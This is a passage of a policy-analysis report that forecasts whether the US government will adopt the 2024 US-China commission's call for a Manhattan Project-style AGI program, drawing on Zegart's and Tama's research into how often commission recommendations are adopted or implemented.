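# Forecasting whether commission recommendations on AGI become actual programs

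## What the commission asked for and how advice becomes a program

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a twelve-member panel that advises the US Congress on trade with China and its effects on national security. The first recommendation in its annual report, sent to Congress on 19 November 2024, was a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Congress can adopt all, part or none of this advice. Much of the evidence for forecasting whether and when Congress will act comes from the history of other commissions and other large programs.

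### The recommendation

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI, modeled on the wartime project that produced the first atomic bombs. It paired this request with two specific measures.

One would have Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority "and associated funding" for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally grants agencies much of their money a year at a time, and a company that has to build a data center wants a longer commitment.

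The other measure would give the project priority for supplies. Congress would direct the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government place its orders ahead of private customers' orders. That same week, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the government would come first for every AI chip Nvidia sells, for capacity in existing data centers and for industrial transformers, though it could not seize anyone's property.

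The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. (The online list, the USCC's *Recommendations*, has "usurp" where the printed report has "surpass".) A system as capable as an ordinary professional in every field would meet the first standard but not the second. The commission's staff kept the 2024 definition in a March 2026 paper, the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026). A forecaster needs to choose one standard, and the first is more usable because a claim about every task would be hard to check.

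The case for the program is weaker than its place at the top of the list of recommendations suggests. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter it comes from, describes the United States as the leader in AI models and total computing power, and China's record in AI as mixed. Ball found neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" anywhere in the 800-page report outside the recommendation itself. He thought some of the commissioners had inserted the recommendation to see how the public would react.

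### The commission and the people behind the proposal

Congress created the USCC on 30 October 2000 through that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense law to which legislators attach many other measures. Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Commissioner Michael Kuiken recalled in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved closer trade but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose the commissioners, who held six public hearings for the 2024 report, took testimony from 59 witnesses and approved the text unanimously.

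Policy commissions can only advise and lack the power to carry out what they recommend, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), which counts more than 170 panels that Congress has set up since 1989. Most such panels are temporary and have a particular task. The USCC, by contrast, issues a new list of recommendations every November. Its members can repeat a proposal until Congress listens, but each list also competes with the one before.

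So far the newer lists have focused on other topics. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the 2025 report's call for a sweeping initiative on quantum technology. For 2026, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations, and those on AI dealt with security checks on open-weight Chinese models and exports of advanced chips. That summary does not mention an AGI program, but it is too short to cover all 30 recommendations.

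The 2024 idea came from Kuiken. He told Axios early in 2025 that he had "put this idea on the table", and that the commissioners should assume China could surprise them at any time. At the hearing on the report's release, he argued that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Kuiken has experience turning proposals into law. According to his official USCC biography, *Mike Kuiken*, he devised the legislative strategy for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, while working for Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. He also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company that could compete for the contracts he has in mind.

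*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) traces the proposal to years of talk in Silicon Valley, which reached a wide audience in 2024 through the essays of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the argument more bluntly: "China is racing towards AGI." Tong's Reuters story of the same day, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quoted the remark without supporting evidence. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group that Kuiken advises, later offered some evidence. In January 2025, its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* named two Beijing research institutes that openly aimed to achieve AGI, and noted that the United States had no national program of that name. Two institutes with that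 aim do not amount to a national crash program.

The day after the release, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called an AGI race a "suicide race", arguing that nobody knows how to control a system that is better than humans at AI research. People who wanted a national program also disagreed about its form. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred a public, civilian program modeled on the Apollo moon program to a secret military one.

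### What the recommendation left open

The commissioners did not name a dollar amount. For comparison, Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Ball thought the open-ended commitment could cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

The commissioners also did not say who would run the program. Kuiken told Axios that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that on the details "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Ball listed questions someone would have to decide: whether the leading companies would merge, whose technical approach the program would use, whether the companies' many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would let the public use the result.

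This vagueness makes full adoption harder, because a legislator who likes the idea has almost no text to copy into a bill. But it makes partial adoption easier to claim, since so many different acts could pass for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort.

### From report to program

Between the report and a working program lie several decisions, which different people take at different times.

The commissioners must first agree on a report, which they did in 2024. The proposal then needs an official or legislator with the power to push it through. Kuiken could not do this himself, since commissioners have no vote in Congress. In early 2025 the commissioners were still taking the report to lawmakers and administration officials, while Congress was busy with the budget. Many proposals probably end at this stage without anyone having to vote against them, because no legislator takes them up.

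A champion then needs a legal instrument, either a bill or an executive order. Bills stall in committee, or on the floor when a few senators object. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In the same month, AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The blocked bills concerned safety rather than a project to build AGI, but a bill for such a project would also have to pass the Senate.

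If a bill passes, it will usually be an authorization, a law that permits a program, states its purpose, gives an agency its powers and often sets a ceiling on spending. This kind of law would grant the multiyear contracting authority that the USCC wanted. Sponsors like to attach authorizations to the NDAA because Congress passes one every year, but the House and Senate negotiators who write the final text can drop any provision.

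An authorization normally provides no money. Funding requires an appropriation, a separate law that allows an agency to spend a given amount, generally for a given year. Congress can authorize a large sum for a program and then appropriate only a fraction of it, or nothing, in which case the program exists only on paper. But Congress can fund programs when it wants to. According to an article in Lawfare, it put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project with industry after American chipmakers fell behind Japan's.

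Once an agency has the money, it must name a director, hire staff and write contracts. Under Kuiken's plan, the new organization might be a contracting office rather than a laboratory, with the companies doing the research. Departments can fight over who is in charge. Officials then have to spend the money, and a later Congress can cut the next year's funding or a new president can lose interest. A government adopts a recommendation when it formally accepts all or part of it by law, order or budget. Implementation means carrying the recommendation out, and it can fail even when every earlier step has succeeded.

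Once the report exists, six steps remain: a champion, a bill or order, authorization, appropriation, organization, and spending. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of success if the one before it succeeded. The chance of completing all six is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. In practice, the chances can rise or fall together. A president or committee chair who badly wants the program raises all six, and an alarming event can do the same.

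### What a president can do alone

Some of these steps do not need Congress. A president can issue an order, name a person to lead, and tell agencies to use the powers and budgets they already have. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media in October 2026 and put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it. The force had a head and three vice chairs almost at once, but its first task is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, not to build anything.

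A president can also grant priority ratings, which rest largely on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposed that the president invoke the act to speed up production of data center components. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, the executive branch could grant the DX rating without the instruction the USCC wanted from Congress.

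Presidents can shift some funds between existing purposes, within limits that Congress sets, but they seem unlikely to find anything like $100 billion a year that way. Of the commission's requests, a president could therefore supply the name, the office and the priority status. New contracting powers and funds on that scale would have to come from Congress.

### Base rates and the question to forecast

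In the forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a reader asked how often governments carry out such recommendations. Someone replied with a link to a prediction market, a site where people bet on events, but few people had traded on it yet. Nobody offered a historical rate.

The reader wanted a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. Two of the builder's last ten kitchens were ready in that time, so the base rate is 20 percent. But the new kitchen is small, and two of the three small kitchens among those ten were on time, which gives 67 percent. The small kitchens are more similar to the new one, but there are so few of them that one more delay would have halved the figure. Both figures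 are valid, and they differ because they rest on different choices of what counts as comparable.

The AGI recommendation belongs to several reference classes. It is one of hundreds of proposals that the USCC has made since its founding. It comes from an agenda commission, which advances a policy when there is no crisis, rather than a crisis commission, which a government sets up after a disaster, attack or scandal. It is also a proposal for a very large technology program, and there have been few of those. Much of the disagreement over the forecast is about which class to start from and how far the unusual features of AI justify moving away from it.

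This report forecasts whether, and by when, the US government will set up a Government AGI project, meaning a publicly funded and directed program whose stated aim is to build AGI. An office that studies AI's risks does not qualify, and neither does a contract to buy a company's existing models. Adopting only part of the recommendation, such as the DX rating, is easier and has its own probability. A project could also start for reasons unrelated to the USCC, so the chance that one appears is higher than the chance that the commission's advice produces it.

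Some expect governments to shelve this recommendation, as they do most of what commissions recommend. Others think commissions get results when a disaster or scandal has made it harder for governments to do nothing, so the odds depend on whether AI causes such a crisis. Still others expect the race with China and the power of the technology itself to lead the US government to start its own project, whatever happens to the 2024 report.

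## The view that most commission advice is shelved

Sceptics expect little to come of the AGI recommendation because little comes of most recommendations. Their best evidence is in *Spying Blind* (2007), by the political scientist Amy Zegart. She counted the recommendations on terrorism and intelligence that the US government received in the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and examined what it did with them.

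### Twelve studies and 340 recommendations

Zegart looked for every major unclassified study of American intelligence and counterterrorism published between January 1991 and September 2001, and found twelve. Six came from high-profile bipartisan commissions, three from think tanks, and three from inside the government, including the FBI's own strategic plan. Together the studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence.

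She relied on people closer to the events to judge what became of each recommendation. Between June 2003 and January 2005 she interviewed members and staff of the original studies and officials in the agencies concerned, and she checked government documents. At least two sources had to classify each recommendation as fully implemented, partially implemented, not implemented, or "don't know." Where they disagreed, she took the more favorable answer. She had already dropped 20 recommendations that proposed no real action or dealt only with cost savings, and she dropped another 25 when three sources could not settle what had happened.

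By Zegart's count, the agencies had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations, or 10 percent. They had carried out 30 more in part and seven to an unknown extent. The other 268, or 79 percent, led to no action. Even the 35 were modest. Zegart's blog post *9/11: Hindsight Bias?* (2007) describes them as mostly suggestions to "study the problem more". One asked the service that monitored foreign broadcasts to reexamine its mission.

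Her coding rules favored the agencies, so harsh coding is unlikely to explain the low figure. Even if all 25 recommendations she dropped as undecidable had concerned intelligence and the agencies had carried out every one, the share fully implemented would have been 16 percent. However, she measured implementation, which is a stricter test than formal adoption, and the political scientist Jordan Tama disputes her conclusions partly for that reason.

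A better reason for caution in using her figure as a base rate for commissions is that only 97 of the 340 recommendations came from the six commissions. Another 74 came from the staff of the House Intelligence Committee, and 54 came from the FBI's plan for itself. The 79 percent covers advice to intelligence agencies in general, not just advice from commissions.

Zegart also found that 84 percent of the recommendations dealt with the same four problems: personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, and recruiting spies. If several panels ask for the same reform and the government does not make it, that counts as several failures, although the government may have made only one decision. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 340.

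### Why agencies resist

Zegart's explanation starts inside the agencies, where people grow attached to routines and specialists in one office cannot see what another office knows. The US Army kept a horse cavalry until the Second World War. In the late 1990s George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declared that officials must serve a tour in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, but every agency, including his own CIA, ignored him. A company that cannot adapt may go bankrupt, but agencies rarely face that threat. Zegart cites a pilot study by Herbert Kaufman, who found that 85 percent of the agencies in a 1923 sample still existed fifty years later.

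Outside pressure is also weak because the people who could apply it gain little. Presidents have limited time and political capital, and voters don't reward them for a better CIA personnel system. Members of Congress have the same problem, and they also tend to prefer scattered agencies because each one gives some committee something to oversee. Rival departments treat reform as a fight over authority. When Congress was designing the CIA in 1947, the departments of State, Justice, War and Navy worked together to strip it of the power to coordinate them.

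The largest changes usually need a law, which must win several majorities in both houses, so opponents have many chances to stop or weaken it. "The greater the proposed change, the stronger the resistance will be," Zegart writes. In a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Spying Blind*, she told reformers that they needed "battle plans" rather than "blueprints". The AGI recommendation had no budget and no lead agency, so it fell well short of a battle plan.

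It is less clear how well this account fits an AGI project. Most of Zegart's recommendations asked existing agencies to change their habits or give up power, whereas an AGI project would be new, and companies would do much of the work. Zegart also points out that members of Congress like to win projects for their districts, and a program that builds data centers would have many to offer. The same self-interest that blocked reform of the CIA could therefore help a spending program. This argument is stronger for contracts worth a few billion dollars than for a program costing around $100 billion a year, money Congress would have to raise, borrow or take from other programs.

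### Advice that Congress is free to ignore

The fiscal commission of 2010 had advantages that the USCC lacks. President Obama set it up by executive order to find ways to reduce the federal deficit. Twelve of its 18 members were sitting members of Congress, so some legislators already understood the plan. Democratic leaders had said they would bring a plan to a vote if 14 members endorsed it. In December 2010, 11 members from both parties endorsed the plan. It never became law, and in March 2012 the House rejected a budget modeled on it by 382 votes to 38.

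The USCC voted unanimously for its 2024 report, but no rule required Congress to act on it. The vote may be a weaker mandate than it looks, because commissioners can agree more easily when their agreement commits nobody to raise a tax or cut a benefit.

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for legislators, describes three complaints about commissions. Critics say legislators use them to avoid blame, taking credit for tackling a hard subject and blaming the panel if its answer is unpopular. They also object that commissioners are not accountable to voters and may meet in private. Finally, they question the value for money, since a commission can cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million and Congress can ignore the result. The service notes the charge that decision-makers mostly ignore commissions, but gives no count to support it. It also lists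 benefits, such as time to study a subject in depth and findings that both parties can accept.

The complaint that commissions are set up to deflect blame does not fit the USCC well. In a note to her book, Zegart reports an analysis of 668 commissions created between 1981 and 2001. Of those on foreign policy, 61 percent worked largely out of public view to give senior officials new facts or ideas, compared with 32 percent of those on domestic policy. The USCC, a standing panel that briefs Congress on China every year, seems closer to this type than to a panel that a president sets up to quiet a scandal. Like most of the panels in Zegart's study, it is a sincere effort, but sincerity does not get its advice adopted.

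Military base closures show what it takes to get a commission's advice adopted. Most legislators agreed that the country had too many bases, but each wanted to protect the one at home. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, Congress had a commission draw up a list of closures. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. The USCC's advice, by contrast, lapses if Congress does nothing. Congress could hardly copy the base-closure arrangement for an AGI project, because the project would need a new appropriation every year and closing a base does not.

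### What became of the 2024 key recommendations

In a summary of the USCC's 32 recommendations of 2024, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that the commission's proposals are "often not acted upon". It added that the incoming Trump administration might advance some of them. The record so far of the ten recommendations that the USCC designated as key gives some support to both remarks.

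The clearest success concerns small parcels. The "de minimis" exemption in Section 321 of the Tariff Act of 1930 let goods worth less than $800 enter the country duty free. The commissioners asked Congress to end it for goods sold through online marketplaces. According to *Section 321 De Minimis*, by the customs firm GHY, President Trump ended the exemption for China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and for every other country on 29 August. In July 2025, less than eight months after the commission reported, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law that repeals the exemption from 1 July 2027.

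After the Supreme Court ruled on the emergency powers behind the president's tariffs, the administration kept the de minimis exemption suspended by switching to another legal authority, as Thomson Reuters' *Sunset of de minimis* explains. In June 2026 the customs agency wrote an indefinite suspension into its own rules, which KPMG's *CBP suspends de minimis exemption* (2026) summarizes. The recommendation was easy to adopt because it took only a few lines in a bill that was already moving, brought in revenue, and required no new organization. The commissioners also wanted more staff and technology for customs enforcement, which the repeal does not address.

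China's trade status is a harder case for the view that recommendations succeed when they have champions. The commissioners asked Congress to repeal permanent normal trade relations, which give Chinese goods the same ordinary tariff rates as goods from most other countries. The idea already had support in Congress and some sympathy in the White House. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had introduced a repeal bill on 14 November 2024, five days before the commission reported. Three senators had introduced an identical bill earlier that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Legislation Introduced in Congress Proposes Ending Normal Trade Relations with China* (2024). Sponsors reintroduced the legislation in January 2025, as Inside Trade's *Moolenaar, Suozzi, Cotton, Banks reintroduce bill to strip China's PNTR* (2025) reported, after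 President Trump told officials in a memo to assess proposals of this kind.

Nearly two years later the status was still in place. IANS's *US Senator proposes ending China's normal trade status, raising import tariffs* (2026) reported on 18 November that Senator Tammy Baldwin had announced another repeal bill. Supporters can answer that the policy has changed even without a new law. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar introduces first bipartisan bill to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations* argues that tariffs under three administrations have "effectively already revoked" the status. Baldwin's office wants the change in a statute because a president can alter tariffs and courts can strike them down. If the test is formal adoption, this recommendation has got no further than a bill.

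The commissioners also asked Congress to consider restricting or banning Chinese humanoid robots and remotely monitored energy equipment. In September 2026, Harrell was still urging the House Select Committee to act before such robots became established in the American market (*Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy*, 2026). The USCC asked again in 2025 for a ban on Chinese energy storage systems with remote monitoring. These requests are indirect evidence that no general ban was in force when they were made.

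In the table, "not traced" stands for an unknown outcome, which is different from no action.

| No. | Request to Congress in 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 | Source for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fund a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program | Not traced | None |
| II | End the duty-free exemption for small parcels | Adopted; repeal takes effect in July 2027 | KPMG, GHY |
| III | End tax breaks for investments in listed Chinese companies | Not traced | None |
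| IV | Strengthen export controls | Not traced; related requests in the 2025 list | USCC |
| V | Oversee Chinese involvement in biotechnology and invest in the US industry | Not traced; related request in the 2025 list | USCC |
| VI | Restrict or ban Chinese humanoid robots and remotely monitored energy equipment | No general ban, on indirect evidence | Harrell, USCC |
| VII | Create an office to oversee US investment in China | Not traced | None |
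| VIII | Strengthen product recall powers over Chinese sellers | Not traced | None |
| IX | Repeal China's permanent normal trade status | Introduced as a bill | IANS |
| X | Order a classified assessment of the ability to spot Chinese war preparations | Not traced | None |

Of the ten recommendations, one was adopted, one led to a bill, one led to a request but no general ban, and the outcomes of seven are unknown. The share adopted could be anywhere from one in ten to eight in ten, so the lower figure does not confirm Zegart's 10 percent. Some of the seven have probably advanced. Congress was already debating investment in China and Chinese biotechnology companies before the commission reported, and such provisions often pass in the NDAA with little notice. The classified assessment could exist without any public sign of it.

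Whether the AGI program was shelved depends on whether any federal AI program since 2024 counts as part of it, which is a dispute about the details of those programs. The commissioners have not publicly pressed the point, and none of their nine public key recommendations of 2025 repeats the request. The tenth is classified, and the USCC says only that it relates to competition with China in advanced technology.

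### What a raw count misses

A count like this can give the commission too much credit. Both of its best-known trade proposals were in circulation before November 2024. According to ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (June 2024), the House Select Committee had already investigated small parcels and got the Department of Homeland Security to step up inspections. President Trump also had his own reason to act, since his order aimed to prevent tariff evasion and deceptive shipping, according to Thompson Hine's *CBP issues interim final rules indefinitely suspending the de minimis exemption* (2026). The exemption might well have ended on the same dates without the commission's recommendation. Showing that the commission made a difference would take evidence such as a sponsor who credits it or a bill that copies its text.

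This matters less for forecasting whether an AGI project appears at all, but it means a high adoption rate may only show that commissioners like to recommend what legislators already want.

The count can also give too little credit, because shelved recommendations are sometimes adopted later. In Zegart's study, almost none of the 94 recommendations on coordination among intelligence agencies had succeeded by September 2001. In 2004 Congress passed a law that created the National Counterterrorism Center and a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies. Brookings' *9/11 and the reinvention of the U.S. intelligence community* attributes the law's passage to the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, criticism during the 2004 election campaign, and lobbying by the families of the victims. A count at the end of 2004 would have moved a good number of those recommendations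 out of the "no action" column.

Zegart would not have called all of them successes, since years after the attacks she still thought effective intelligence unlikely. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) reached a milder judgment that August, finding meaningful improvements and persistent gaps.

Congress has also acted on the USCC's advice without a disaster to prompt it. In 2017 the USCC made proposals on screening foreign investment in American companies, and by its own account Congress adopted many of them in a 2018 law. Congress never enacted the fiscal commission's plan, but in 2011 it capped annual spending, which the plan had also proposed. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether to count that as partial adoption.

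The 10 percent figure also depends on how long the recommendations had to take effect. More than half of those in Zegart's study date from 1996 or earlier, so a typical one had about five years before the September 11 attacks. Ten percent over five years is roughly 2 percent a year, or 4 percent if partial implementation counts. At that pace, two years without an AGI program would be normal even for a recommendation that Congress eventually adopts. But the pace is uneven, as the law of 2004 shows, and the agencies reached 10 percent mainly by agreeing to further study. A sceptic would put the rate lower for a new program costing tens of billions of dollars, and would raise it only for a specific reason, such as a committed president or a bill that includes funding.

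## The view that commissions succeed after a crisis

Most of the panels in Zegart's study reported during the 1990s, when no recent disaster was pushing politicians to reorganize the intelligence agencies. Jordan Tama argues in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) that this timing largely explains why so little came of their advice. He agrees with the sceptics that agenda commissions rarely change policy, but he found that crisis commissions often do, even when a president appointed them mainly to escape criticism. If he is right, the AGI proposal was unlikely to succeed in November 2024 because no AI disaster or scandal was pressing Congress to act, and its chances could improve quickly if one occurred.

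### Why a crisis helps

Congress and the president often leave in place arrangements that many of them dislike. The parties distrust each other, agencies resist losing authority, and most major bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to end debate. Even politicians who agree that an arrangement should change may disagree about how to change it, and it stays in place while they argue.

A commission can give policymakers one plan to settle on. Tama calls such a plan a "focal point", a term from bargaining theory. Two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city and cannot phone each other might both go to the main railway station, even if it isn't the best place to meet, because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, a senator who would have written the plan differently may support it because she expects enough of her colleagues to support it too.

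Tama argues that a commission's plan carries more weight than other published plans because the commission's members are independent, well known and drawn from both parties. A cautious legislator can therefore take a unanimous report as a sign that the plan is sound and safe to vote for. He thinks expertise matters much less. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama (2011) quotes the former secretary of state James Baker, who liked to see "has-beens" on commissions because they had no political ax to grind.

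Agenda commissions often have the same credibility, but officials who can live with the status quo do not urgently need a plan. After a crisis, officials do need one, because they feel they must change something and often cannot agree on what, as Tama explains in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. He defines a crisis as a situation marked by a disaster or a government scandal, because he can identify those events, whereas political pressure is hard to measure.

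Tama's opening example is a panel that almost nobody expected to matter. In January 2004 the head of the search for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction told Congress that he had found no evidence of any. Within days President Bush, who was running for reelection, appointed a commission under former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman to examine the intelligence agencies. Democrats complained that its mandate left out the White House's own use of the intelligence. In March 2005 the panel made 74 proposals. One would reorganize the FBI's national security work, and another would create a national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the change at the bureau, but Bush overruled him, and both new units existed within a year. A Justice Department official told Tama that the changes "wouldn't have happened but for the commission".

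In this case the panel's report helped a president impose his will on his own agencies, a point Tama develops in a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*. Reforms that commissions inspire often centralize power, which presidents tend to like. An AGI project would also centralize power, since it would put under one director work that is now spread over several departments and companies.

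Other researchers question where a commission's credibility comes from. In *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, Miller and Reeves (2017) report four survey experiments that cast doubt on the idea that the public sees presidential commissions as more credible or effective than other kinds of presidential action. Tama's theory could still hold, because a focal point can work among legislators even if voters are indifferent. *Fixing the national security state*, a University of Cambridge dissertation, argues that commissioners earn credibility through the investigation itself, by finding and publicizing the government's errors with the help of an aggressive professional staff. A panel that recommends a new technology program has no failure to investigate, so it would have to rely on its members' reputations.

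### How Tama measured influence

Tama collected all 51 US national security commissions that reported between the start of the Reagan administration in 1981 and the end of 2006. To qualify, a panel had to be temporary, include at least one private citizen, be due to deliver its final report within four years, and have only advisory power. That last condition excludes the base-closure commissions.

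He used two measures. The first was whether the government adopted a panel's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. For the second, he interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and government officials and asked them to rate a panel's impact on policy from one (none) to five (very large). He then ran statistical tests that controlled for other differences between panels, and wrote case studies of eight panels on terrorism to see whether they had caused the changes that followed.

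The median panel scored 2.95, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. These figures appear in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), in which three scholars reviewed Tama's book and Tama replied. Many of the raters had served on the panels, so they had some reason to remember their work as important.

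The tests supported all three of Tama's main predictions. According to his book's last chapter, *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* (Tama 2011), panels were more likely to influence policy if they responded to a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, or if they had a fairly narrow mandate. He later published the data in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013), which extends them to January 2009 with a response rate of 79 percent.

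### How often governments adopt the advice

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, turned Tama's findings into two percentages in *Recipe for Success* (2025). Tama had given two similar figures comparing unanimous with divided panels in *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed* (Just Security, 2021).

| Type of panel | Share of recommendations | How the source describes success | Source |
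|---|---|---|---|
| Executive commission after a crisis | About half | "Implemented" | FDD |
| Commission without a crisis | About 31 percent | "Fully adopted" | FDD |
| Unanimous report | About half of the most important | Adopted | Just Security |
| Report with dissents | About a third of the most important | Adopted | Just Security |

FDD's two figures are hard to compare. Tama counted both full and partial adoption, but "implemented" is a stricter term than "adopted," and "fully adopted" excludes the partial cases. If the figure of one half includes partial adoption and the 31 percent does not, the true gap between the two groups is smaller than 19 points. The first group also consists only of executive panels, while the second includes panels that Congress created, so some of the gap is due to executive origin. Tama's statistical tests separated the effect of a crisis from that of executive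 origin, so the evidence for the direction of the crisis effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Both percentages are also far above Zegart's 10 percent, partly because she required implementation. She also counted every recommendation, while Tama looked only at the main ones.

Tama cites an older finding that is much weaker, though it seems to favor commissions even more. In 1975 Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions and found that about half had at least one important recommendation acted on. He counted panels with some success, whereas FDD's figures are shares of recommendations. Suppose a panel makes five important recommendations and each has a 13 percent chance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. Wolanin's result is therefore compatible with a success rate for single recommendations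 not far above Zegart's.

None of these rates was measured on proposals as large as the AGI program. The successes include embassy security and the reorganization of existing agencies, which need far less new money than a program costing $100 billion a year. Tama gives the size of the stakes as one reason Congress did not enact the 2010 fiscal commission's plan. He argues that taxes and benefits affect most Americans directly, while changes to national security institutions usually do not.

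### What else helps a panel

Tama argues that executive panels do better mainly because they are faster. A president can appoint one with a directive, while Congress has to pass a law and then wait for party leaders to choose the members. By the time a congressional panel reports, the public may have lost interest. Its members also tend to be further apart politically. Even so, Congress created 29 of the 45 national security panels set up between 1993 and 2011.

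After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa in August 1998, the executive branch and Congress each set up a panel. The executive panel, under Admiral William Crowe, led to important improvements in embassy security. The congressional panel, the National Commission on Terrorism under Paul Bremer, did not bring about reform. But Crowe's panel also had a narrower mandate, so we can't tell from these two cases whether that or its executive origin mattered more. A narrow mandate helps because fewer officials have to agree to the changes and the commissioners have less to disagree about.

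About two-thirds of Tama's panels issued unanimous reports, and their main recommendations did better than those of divided panels. Unanimity may only partly explain this, because mild proposals are easier for both commissioners and Congress to agree on. Tama concedes that getting bland advice adopted is no great achievement. Still, he has a plausible explanation for why private citizens reach agreement more often than sitting legislators do. A legislator can win publicity by breaking ranks, whereas a retired official on a commission knows that dissent will weaken the group's only influence.

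Commissioners also have to promote their report. Harold Brown, who took over a review of the intelligence agencies after its first chairman, Les Aspin, died in 1995, told Tama that getting anything through Congress takes "a full-court press", and admitted that his panel had not tried one. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, asked whether panels that make fewer recommendations do better. Tama found no clear evidence that they do, but he found that journalists and lawmakers rarely discuss more than a handful of a panel's proposals. The USCC put its AGI proposal first in a list of 32, which is a good start by that standard.

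Another reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, asked whether a commission needs a champion in government. Tama answered that it does, but that the champion sometimes appears only after the report is published. So the AGI program could still succeed even without a prominent sponsor in its first months. Commissions can also succeed without a crisis. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018, got many of its proposals into law without one, helped by members who sat on the relevant committees.

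### Hart-Rudman and the Department of Homeland Security

The US Commission on National Security/21st Century, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, reported in January 2001. It warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years, and its main proposal was a single homeland security agency. The *New York Times* ran no article about the warning at the time. President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined a briefing on the recommendations.

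Terrorists struck eight months later. Journalists went back to the report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Governmental Affairs Committee, called Hart and Rudman to testify. He then introduced a bill based on their proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined some 22 organizations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist."

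That is one aide's opinion, and it is hard to test. After an attack on that scale, Congress would surely have done something about domestic security, and legislators might have thought of creating a department without the commission. The commission's clearest contribution was to have a detailed proposal ready when Lieberman needed one. Dahl compares it to an idea on a shelf that policymakers could take down.

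The case also shows that whether a proposal counts as adopted can depend on lucky timing. This one became law 22 months after the report, just inside Tama's two-year limit. If the attacks had come a year later and Congress had then moved at the same speed, it would have missed the limit. The Hart-Rudman panel is also an agenda commission by Tama's definition, because no crisis prompted its creation. If he coded it that way, a proposal that needed a disaster to pass raised the adoption rate for agenda commissions, and the rate for proposals that never get a crisis is lower than the published figures suggest.

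The USCC's recommendation could follow a similar path. Its text is public, and a senator could cite it the day after a shock. But the September 11 attacks were the kind of event that Hart and Rudman had warned of, and their remedy fitted it. An accident involving a powerful AI system would more naturally raise demand for safety rules than for a government project to build something more powerful. News that China was about to reach AGI would fit the USCC's proposal much better. This would be a crisis in the broad sense of an unexpected event that puts politicians under pressure, but Tama classified his panels by disasters and government scandals, and it would be neither. We can therefore learn little from his numbers about the kind of shock that would help the AGI program most.

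### The 9/11 Commission and its weakened director

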